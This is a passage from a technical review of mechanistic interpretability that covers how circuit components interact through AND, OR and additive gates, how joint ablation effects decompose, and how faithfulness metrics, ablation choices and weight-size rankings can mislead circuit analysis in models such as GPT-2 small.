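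They tried this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For each kind of gate, they measured the receiving component's effect on the output with one or both of two incoming edges in place. The numbers are changes in KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities shift.

| Gate | Both edges | One edge | The other edge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
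| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 |

The match is close, but some agreement was guaranteed because the labels come from the same kinds of test. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If one search keeps many more than the other, some additive edges end up labelled AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers roughly equal.

When paths interact through AND and OR gates, a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still be incomplete. In one small example, *A*₁ and *A*₂ feed an AND gate, *A*₃ and *A*₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. The smallest set of inputs that reproduces the full output is *A*₁, *A*₂ and either *A*₃ or *A*₄. Removing that set leaves part of the output, because the remaining input keeps the OR gate on. The smallest set whose removal eliminates the output is *A*₃, *A*₄ and either *A*₁ or *A*₂. Neither set contains all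 four inputs, although all four contribute to the output.

Chen and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used each of three search methods to find 100 edges by removal alone, and deleting those edges left the model 73% to 76% accurate on the IOI task. When they searched by removal and restoration together, deleting the 100 edges they found left it 51% to 66% accurate. The combined search also gave more consistent circuits across random starts, as we would expect if some of the variation came from arbitrary choices within OR gates.

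In the IOI circuit, the edges entering an AND gate mostly came from heads with different roles. An induction head, for example, needed both the heads that detect a repeated name and the heads that record the previous token. Edges entering an OR gate mostly came from heads with the same role, which fits the idea that these heads act as backups. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, so adding contributions may still capture much of what a circuit does. But these three kinds of gate can't describe every interaction. Chen and colleagues note that their method misses XOR, which responds when exactly one of two inputs is present.

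### Splitting a joint effect

Most interactions in a trained model are partial, so a number describes them better than a gate label. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive such numbers for any set of components. They compare an original prompt with a counterfactual one, and define three quantities for a single component *A*:

- The removal effect is how far the output falls when the model runs on the original prompt but *A* produces its output from the counterfactual prompt.
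- The restoration effect, $P_A$, is how far the output rises when the model runs on the counterfactual prompt but *A* produces its output from the original.
- The individual interaction, $I_A$, is the removal effect minus the restoration effect. It is positive if *A* matters more when the rest of the model is processing the original prompt.

Now take two components. Let *Y* be the output on the original prompt, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ the outputs with one component removed, and $Y_{AB}$ the output with both removed. Adding and subtracting the single removals gives

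$$Y - Y_{AB} = (Y - Y_A) + (Y - Y_B) + \underbrace{(Y_A + Y_B - Y_{AB} - Y)}_{X_{AB}}$$

The last term, $X_{AB}$, is the cross-interaction, or what the joint removal costs beyond the two separate removals. Each removal effect is a restoration effect plus an individual interaction, so

$$Y - Y_{AB} = P_A + P_B + I_A + I_B + X_{AB}$$

Here are the terms for the two small gates, with zero as the counterfactual value of each input:

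| Gate | Restoration effects | Individual interactions | Cross-interaction | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 + 0 | 1 + 1 | −1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 + 1 | −1 − 1 | +1 | 1 |

The two kinds of interaction have opposite signs here. An input to the AND gate adds more when the other input is present, so its individual interaction is positive. Removing each input separately counts the same loss twice, so the cross-interaction is negative. Each input in these gates interacts only with the other, but in a transformer, an individual interaction covers a component's relations with everything that bypasses it, so it need not be opposite in sign to any particular cross-interaction.

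Larger sets also have a cross-interaction for every group of three or more components. A set of *k* components has 2<sup>*k*</sup> − *k* − 1 cross-interactions, which is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Removing the whole set gives only the sum of these interactions.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these effects on 1,000 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, each paired with a sentence containing three unrelated names. The table shows six of the heads (small differences are due to rounding). S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

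| Head | Role | Restoration | Individual interaction | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.11 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | +0.37 | −1.25 |

Among the model's 144 heads, head 9.9 ranks first by the effect of restoring it but twelfth by the effect of removing it. Removing head 9.6, another name mover, makes the model do better. Head 8.6 ranks first by removal and 133rd by restoration, because its output helps only when the heads it works with are also active. Both rankings are valid, but a researcher who kept only the top heads would describe a different circuit depending on which ranking they used.

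Cross-interactions show which heads depend on which. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that supplies it with information about the repeated name had negative cross-interactions, as in an AND gate. The largest, −0.50, was between heads 8.6 and 5.5. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive cross-interactions, because the negative name movers lower the logit difference more when the S-inhibition heads are working. Removing head 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 once head 8.6 is gone. A positive cross-interaction therefore isn't enough to identify an OR gate, since these heads are not backups for each other.

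Researchers can't identify a backup from an individual interaction either. For three of four backup heads that behave like name movers, removing the three main name movers changed the effect of removing the head by at most 0.02. Yet all four had negative individual interactions, which could suggest that they duplicate the main name movers.

The interaction between two large groups of heads can be larger than the effect of one of them. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit was in place and subtracted 1.08 when it was removed. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the second effect minus the first, or −2.52. Any single number for the contribution of those 118 heads would be misleading unless it also said whether the circuit was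 in place.

The same method showed overlap in a task where the model must complete phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work by Hanna and colleagues had described GPT-2 small's early MLPs mostly as a chain. Removing MLP 1 lowered the score for later years by 0.37 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, but removing both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum. The two MLPs therefore overlap in function, which testing each one alone wouldn't reveal.

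Some sets of components interact less strongly. When Gong and colleagues removed randomly chosen heads as a group, the loss was close to the sum of the losses from removing each head separately. The interaction is strongest among heads that contribute to the same task, which are the heads an explanation usually groups together.

### Why the prompts matter

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of an individual interaction:

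$$I_A = \delta_A^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_A$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the output as a function of the stream. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the rest of the model responds linearly, which makes $\bar{H}$ zero.

Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by removal and by restoration gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.92 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. So an additive description may work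 well for one comparison and badly for another, even in the same model on the same task.

Researchers also test circuit-finding methods on small transformers whose weights they compile from a known program. Of 129 such models in a standard collection, 99 had practically no individual interactions for any component and input, so success on these models is weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in trained transformers.

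### What the usual remedies give up

Choosing more similar prompts is the simplest way to reduce interactions, but it can hide the mechanism under study. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the outputs of heads that detect repetition change less between them. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 heads ranked by removal effect, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the comparison uses unrelated names. Switching from removal to restoration eliminates the individual interactions from the scores, but it misses most of the same heads because their restoration effects are near zero.

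If we freeze the attention patterns in the three-position example, the two active positions contribute 0.5 each, for an exact total of 1. This correctly shows where the output came from, but no longer shows why the head attended to those positions, or that either could have replaced the other. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this missing information made their graphs "essentially useless". When a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label next to 1945, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

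If we freeze the normalisation factor, the components of lengths 3 and 4 in the example contribute 0.6 and 0 to the logit. This decomposition is exact, but it no longer lets us predict that removing the second component raises the logit to 1. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) instead removes this kind of normalisation from models up to the size of GPT-2 XL. This eliminates the shared factor, but an explanation of the altered model may not apply to the original.

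Linearising an MLP replaces its response with a straight line that is correct for the current input. At *x* = *y* = 1, the AND gate becomes *x* + *y* − 1. Each input contributes 1 and the constant contributes −1, which correctly predicts the output when one input is removed. When both are removed, the prediction is −1 but the true output is 0. The OR gate is flat at this point, so both inputs contribute zero and the constant accounts for the whole output. Linearisation therefore explains how the current output adds up, but not what happens after a large change.

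Ameisen and colleagues tested how far this limits their linearised model, whose only nonlinearity is a threshold on each feature. They made the same changes to features in the linearised model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger in later layers. The effects differed most in size, which the researchers suspect is due to the missing normalisation.

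The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a component's average effect over every order in which the components could be added. Calculating it doesn't require freezing anything. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide a head's importance among its queries, keys and values, and the three shares always add up to the total. With three parts there are only eight combinations to run, but the number doubles with each additional part.

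Making the scores additive here gives different mechanisms the same score. In the AND gate, an input adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½. In the OR gate, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is again ½. Each input to an ADDER gate, which computes *x*/2 + *y*/2, also gets ½. Integrating path contributions from a baseline of zero gives ½ in all three cases too. These scores divide up the output fairly, but they can't be used to predict the effect of removing one input, which lowers the output by 1 in the AND gate, 0 in the OR gate and ½ in the ADDER gate.

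Scoring pairs of components as well would distinguish these gates, but interactions can involve three components at once. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*) use a function of three random bits that equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any one bit with a random bit makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all three are essential. Yet some standard pair scores are zero for every pair. Others give each pair a score of ¼ or −¼, which looks like an interaction between two bits even though the actual interaction requires all three.

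Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much each component improves the prediction when added to every possible set of the others, and compute three values from these gains. A component's unique value is its smallest gain. Its redundant value is its gain when added alone minus its smallest gain, and its synergistic value is its largest gain minus its gain when added alone. If we measure gains in output, an input to the OR gate has a redundant value of 1, an input to the AND gate has a synergistic value of 1, and their other values are 0. In the IOI circuit, head 9.6 had a negative unique value, which fits Vaidvanathan and colleagues' finding that removing it can help.

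These profiles keep the information that a single score loses, but they no longer add up to the output. Calculating them exactly also requires testing every subset of components. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten components in GPT-2 small, which have 1,024 subsets. All 144 heads would have about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> subsets.

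## How is the performance recovered by a subset of paths measured?

A large model has too many subsets of parts to test them all, so researchers usually pick one and test how much of the behaviour it reproduces alone. They choose a set of prompts and pair each with a counterfactual, such as the same sentence with different names. They then run the model on the original prompts and ablate everything outside the subset, often by replacing its values with those from the counterfactual prompts. The subset's faithfulness is the share of the intact model's score that remains.

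Each of these steps can be done in different ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

### What counts as 0 and 1

Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when the model keeps only the subset *S*, $m(\text{all})$ the average in the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when everything is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

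$$F(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A subset scores 0 if its logit difference matches that of the fully ablated model, and 1 if it matches that of the intact model. Wang and colleagues scored their IOI circuit more simply, as $m(S)$ divided by $m(\text{all})$, so a score of 0 means a logit difference of zero.

The choice of zero point can change the score considerably. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3 and the subset's is 1.5. By the simpler formula, the subset recovers 50%. But if the counterfactual swaps the two names, the fully ablated model favors the wrong name, with a logit difference of −3. Measured from there, the same subset recovers (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 75%, and a subset that favored neither name, with a logit difference of 0, would recover 50%.

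Recovered loss has the same form, with the signs reversed because a lower loss is better:

$$F_L(S) = \frac{L(\varnothing) - L(S)}{L(\varnothing) - L(\text{all})}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that this score can be misleadingly high when the ablated model is confidently wrong. For example, if the intact model has a loss of 0.1 nats and the ablated model a loss of 8, a subset that splits its probability evenly between the two names has a loss of 0.69 and recovers 93%, even though it can't do the task. They suggest using the loss of a simple guess as the zero point. If that guess is an even split between the names, this subset would score 0.

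Like the logit difference, the loss ignores most of the vocabulary, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of every token *t*:

$$D = \sum_t p_{\text{all}}(t)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{all}}(t)}{p_S(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero only if the subset gives every token the same probability as the intact model. On the IOI task, the right name gets about half of the probability, so a subset could preserve the logit difference exactly and still move the other half to quite different words. KL divergence would detect that change, but it doesn't show whether the subset favours the right name too much or too little. It can also fail numerically. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that rounding turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros in Pythia-160M, which made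 the divergence infinite.

### Testing paths instead of components

Ablating a component changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one of those components. The general form of path patching from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acts on whole paths. They unroll the computational graph so that every path has its own input, then give the retained paths the original prompt *x* and all the others the counterfactual *x′*.

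In their two-layer example, the claim that the second layer makes no use of what the first one wrote becomes a run of

$$f_1(f_0(x') + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

Only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ receives the counterfactual, and if the claim is true, the output will not change. Ablating $f_0$ itself would not test this, because it would also change what $f_0$ sends directly to the output.

To score a set of paths, they compare two average distances:

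$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|G(x) - G_S(x, x')|}{\mathbb{E}\,|G(x) - G(x')|}$$

Here *G* is the intact model's output or loss, and $G_S$ is the result when only the paths in *S* receive the original prompt. The numerator can't be negative, so the score never exceeds 100%. It falls below 0% if $G_S$ is further from *G* than the counterfactual result is.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, an induction head's query and value depend only on the token at the position where it reads them, and its key depends only on the head that records the previous token. The claim about the value explained 64% of the induction heads' effect on the loss, the claim about the query 49%, and the claim about the key 53%. All three together explained 28%. When they also let the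 first-layer heads pass on the token at their own position, and made a similar change for the key, the total rose to 49%. Ablating whole first-layer heads could not have separated these claims, because the same heads feed all three inputs.

With so many paths, a full test of this kind often takes too much compute, and most later work on larger models ablates edges or components instead.

### Scores above 100%

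A score above 100% isn't better than 100%. In the five-path example, keeping only the +6 and +4 paths recovers 333% because it leaves out the paths that oppose the answer.

Overshoot also occurs in trained models. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit by ablating edges at the token positions specified in the original work, which they consider the closest match to the original hypothesis, and the median score was well over 100%. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) looked for the edges behind refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One set of 3,000 edges recovered 103.0% of its target. They did not cap the figure at 100%; a cap would make a subset that recovers 333% indistinguishable from one that recovers exactly 100%.

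Whether overshoot is a fault depends on what the subset is for. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, finding the parts that help with a task and finding the parts that explain what the model does. They therefore defined two summaries. Both use $S_k$, the subset that a method selects when it may keep a fraction *k* of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(S_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(S_k)|\,dk$$

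CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. In practice, both areas are estimated with the trapezoidal rule from faithfulness measured at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

The table applies both measures to the five-path example, starting from an empty subset with a score of 0. The last two rows are invented curves for comparison.

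| Order in which paths are added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive first | 200% | 333% | 367% | 267% | 100% | 2.43 | 1.63 |
| Largest absolute value first | 200% | 33% | 167% | 67% | 100% | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Exact match from the first path | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Nothing until the last path | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

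Adding the most positive paths first gives by far the best CPR, well above what an exact match would score. But its CMD is worse than that of a method that recovers nothing until it has kept every path. CMD is more relevant than CPR for explaining how the model arrives at a logit difference of 3. Some papers, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), now report only CMD.

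Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying strong negative components, because those methods include such components early and faithfulness then drops. In the second row, adding the −5 path takes recovery from 200% to 33%. The objection holds if the aim is to list influential components. But the +6 and −5 paths together don't reproduce the model's output, so the penalty is fair when CMD is used to measure how closely the included paths match that output.

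Neither summary is very sensitive to how well explanations with few edges perform. Because the area is computed on a linear scale, subsets that keep more than half of the edges account for half of each score, and subsets that keep less than 1% account for about a hundredth. To judge an explanation built from a few paths, it is better to look at the curve at that explanation's size.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

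Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the subset's is 5 on one and 1 on the other. The subset is off by 2 on each prompt, a mean error of 67%. But these errors cancel in the average, just as opposing paths cancel within one prompt, so both averages are 3 and the subset recovers 100% of the average logit difference.

Researchers sometimes deliberately average before comparing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. If half of the prompts ask which is smaller instead, any general preference for the more common word cancels, and what remains has more to do with the animals. But they warn that averaging also hides it when a subset of paths does too well on some inputs and too badly on others.

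The IOI circuit matches the model much better on average than on single prompts. Miller and colleagues found that its scores varied widely even across the middle half of the prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. They also got a substantially higher score by computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging than by using Wang and colleagues' method of dividing one average by the other.

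Wu and colleagues traced the extreme values to small denominators. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the subset's is 0.51, the subset recovers 5,100%, although the two differ by only 0.5. They studied the choice between singular and plural verbs, the IOI task, and a task about years in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On one verb prompt, a subset of 31 edges had a relative error of 27%, but with more edges the error rose to about 80 times the size of the effect being explained. Such errors persisted when they chose a separate subset for each prompt, so averaging edge scores over prompts didn't cause them. The worst relative errors came from prompts on which the model's logit difference was close to zero, and the absolute errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than elsewhere.

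The scores were also poor because a subset of a given size covered less of the total importance when the model's preference was weak. In those cases, more of the importance was spread over many minor edges.

Wu and colleagues conclude that this variation is largely benign, and they recommend dividing the summed effect of the subset by the summed effect of the model. That does deal with the outliers. If we add the 0.01 prompt to two prompts that the subset matches exactly at 3, the average of the percentages is 1,767% but the ratio of the sums is 108%. It doesn't help with 5 and 1, though, where the denominators are the same and the sums agree. Dividing the total absolute error by the total absolute effect works in both cases:

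$$\frac{\sum_n |s_n - m_n|}{\sum_n |m_n|}$$

Here $m_n$ and $s_n$ are the logit differences of the model and the subset on prompt *n*, measured from the fully ablated value. The result is 67% for the pair of 5 and 1, and 8% for the three prompts. When the output compared is the logit difference, path patching's proportion explained is one minus this quantity.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

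Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit scored 87% when they mean-ablated whole heads outside it, taking token positions into account. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure one step at a time. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave a lower score than mean ablation, though the difference was clear only for heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score, while computing the means from a larger set of sentences raised it. Wang and colleagues might have kept different heads if they had used another of these procedures from the start.

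The score depends on the type of ablation because the ablation helps define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what share of the characters so far are *x*'s. One of its edges carries only positional information, which is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the subset must include the edge, whereas resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the subset can leave the edge out. Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the right edges perfectly when the researchers judged them against the correct subset for resample ablation.

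The blog post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* recommends zero ablation for anyone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for anyone who takes that for granted. A commenter pointed out that a mean over ordinary web text would also remove the expectation of a name, and the authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise. The effect of mean ablation depends on which text is used to compute the mean.

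Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, propose replacing each component with whatever constant gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. This limits the damage from feeding later components unusual values. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, optimal ablation had no clear advantage over mean ablation. For one gradient-based method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 when they selected edges with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation, compared with 0.75 for randomly ranked edges. But they evaluated all the subsets with counterfactual ablation, which favored the subsets selected with it.

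The unit of ablation can matter even more than the value. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words, with different sequences using words from different frequency ranges. They then tested the edges common to every range in two ways. Keeping only those edges gave an accuracy between 12% and 62%, depending on the model. Keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge gave between 51% and 99%. In the largest model, the two tests differed by 85 percentage points. Most earlier studies used something like the second test, so their scores may reflect the chosen components more than the connections in the diagram.

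The ablation value affected accuracy here too. The full circuits had average accuracies between 42% and 96% with resample ablation on the type of input used to find them, but between 14% and 68% with mean ablation. With zero ablation, accuracy fell to near chance for the three larger models.

### Many subsets can score well

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each search three times, with new words from the same frequency range. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Even so, across the five models, circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on another run's test data as on their own. Oskin's searches also found different small sets that were sufficient, and some pairs shared no components. We therefore can't use a high score to identify a single subset as the one responsible for a behaviour.

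Repeating the search helps separate stable edges from replaceable ones. In all but the smallest model, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions (four frequency ranges and a control) closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits.

A high score doesn't show that the subset is necessary either. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measure necessity separately, by ablating the subset and leaving everything else intact:

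$$N(S) = \frac{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{all without } S)}{m(\text{all}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

One input of the OR gate has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0, while one input of the AND gate has a faithfulness of 0 and a necessity of 1. The two measures would always agree if contributions were additive. Necessity minus faithfulness is the individual interaction defined by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, applied to the whole subset and divided by the total effect.

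In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's experiments, either faithfulness or necessity could be higher. A set of 8,000 edges that carried the effect of steering the model away from refusal had a faithfulness of 87% and a necessity of 99.7%. The sycophancy edges that overshot had a faithfulness of 103% and a necessity of 87%.

A subset of paths can be necessary as a whole without each of its members being necessary. In the copying experiment, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the others. But in the four larger models, 52% to 79% of a circuit's edges were missing from at least one other circuit found for the same frequency range.

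### A high score from a different mechanism

A subset can also reach the right answer in a way the intact model doesn't. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, then pruned them to find the part responsible for each of several simple tasks. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated this with two-layer models trained on children's stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same loss, and the circuits looked easy to interpret.

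Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit for a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence with "is" if it began with a man's name and "when" if it began with a woman's. Pruning found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. So the method needs more nodes for a behaviour the model never learned, but not many more.

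The circuits for real tasks also had problems. One head found the name by attending to it in the intact model, but attended equally to every word in the pruned model. The pruned circuit worked only because the nodes it kept were nearly inactive on words other than names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to men's names in the intact model and, after pruning, to women's names with the opposite sign.

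The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. Drori pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The intact model was right on 89% of such sentences and on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the circuits from those runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender sentences.

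A commenter on the post suggested an explanation based on cancellation. If the search can choose which of many nodes to ablate, it can pick important nodes whose effects offset one another. In the five-path example, +6 and −3 match the full output because the omitted −5, +4 and +1 sum to zero. The commenter's remedy is to ablate only some of the omitted nodes at a time, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible. Ablating just −5 gives a logit difference of 8, and ablating just +4 and +1 gives −2, so the subset would fail. Omitted paths that don't matter would pass any such test. The choice needs limits, because an unrestricted adversary can exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

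Normalisation also inflated scores. Pruning shrinks the final residual stream, so normalisation scales up what is left, and a subset that writes too little towards the right answer can still produce the full logit difference. When Drori kept the normalisation factors at their values from the intact run, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This control is sensible but didn't solve the problem, because circuits found with it did better on the same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

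The models were very small, and Drori used zero ablation instead of the original study's mean ablation because zero ablation gave smaller circuits. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results are evidence against choosing circuits only by their size and loss, but they don't settle whether sparse training is useful.

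### What to report

A good score on logits doesn't guarantee that the subset preserves what the model writes. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared two sets of 10,699 edges for refusal. The sets recovered 86% and 71% on the logit-based measure. When the model wrote full responses, the first set preserved 88% of the difference in refusal rates and the second only 30%.

For a subset of paths, a useful set of measurements would include:

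- the raw scores of the intact model, the retained subset and the fully ablated model, with the prompts, counterfactuals, ablation value and unit of ablation used to obtain them
- faithfulness, without a cap at 100%, and necessity, both at the size that the explanation actually uses
- the total absolute error over prompts relative to the total effect, and the errors on the worst prompts
- KL divergence or the quality of generated text, to catch changes that the chosen tokens don't show
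- the score with normalisation factors fixed at their original values
- the score when only some of the omitted paths are ablated
- the scores of random subsets of the same size, and the overlap between subsets from repeated searches
- results on prompts that differ in kind from those used to choose the subset

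## When has ranking terms by size failed?

People usually choose a subset of terms by scoring every term, sorting by score and keeping the top ones. This can fail because the scores are wrong, or because the cut-off drops terms that matter together. In the five-path example, the cut-off is the only problem. Every contribution is exact, but the two largest by absolute value add up to 1 instead of 3. Most of the published failures came from wrong scores.

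### Large weights that do little

The size of a weight is the score that takes the least compute. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out the model's matrices, which gave 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits.

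The model can't set these weights independently. For example, it builds about 17 million direct weights from tokens to logits out of two matrices that together contain only about 2 million numbers. Strengthening a useful weight therefore also changes others. Turner and colleagues call irrelevant or harmful weights interference weights.

Ranking terms by size failed for the model's completion of "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", raises the logit of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Two measures were used to detect such cases.

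Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities would shift (as a KL divergence) if the weight were gone. For a weight *w* into the logit of token *j*, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where *s* is the activity of the weight's source and $p_j$ the probability of the token. With *s* = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08, ten thousand times as much.

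Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

where the second term counts only when *j* is the correct next token *t*. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", only the logarithm remains, and it is negative for any positive weight. The weight can therefore only do harm. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", so it does very little harm. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

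Ranking by size works for some features and fails for others. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the output for the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead barely changes the top of the list. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for Arabic-script tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves those down, but some harmful weights stay near the top because effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output and not whether the change improves it.

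A third feature shows cancellation between paths. It is active on newlines in blocks of code declarations, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. The feature receives position information both directly and through attention, and these two inputs almost cancel. Regressing one on the other across 271 contexts gave a slope of −0.993 and an *r*² of 0.912. Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the input required to activate the feature.

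The feature responds to newlines and not to other whitespace mainly because the other whitespace tokens inhibit it through negative direct weights. Attention to code tokens such as "public" supplies similar input on both. A list of the largest positive weights would show these shared inputs but omit the negative weights that keep the feature off on other whitespace.

Ranking weights by effectiveness works far better than ranking them by size when removing many at once. Deleting the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Ranking by size did worse at every level of pruning. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the ranking. These measures take a lot of compute even for a one-layer model, and Turner and colleagues say they don't scale well to the largest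 models.

A similar problem occurs with whole attention heads. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, tested FLAP, a method for shrinking models that scores heads by the size of their weights and activations. FLAP often removed heads that were necessary for a task but active only on particular inputs. Andersen and colleagues instead multiplied the weights by the difference between a head's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the number of heads needed for similar performance from 87 to 38. But the new score drops heads that behave the same on both prompts, which some circuits also need. The researchers therefore kept the heads chosen by either score and used path patching to decide among them.

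### Effects that nearly cancel in a gradient estimate

Ablating each component separately measures its effect directly, but requires a run of the model for each one. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neurons, counting each once per position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

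Here *n*(*x*) and *n*(*x′*) are the component's activations on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is computed on the original prompt.

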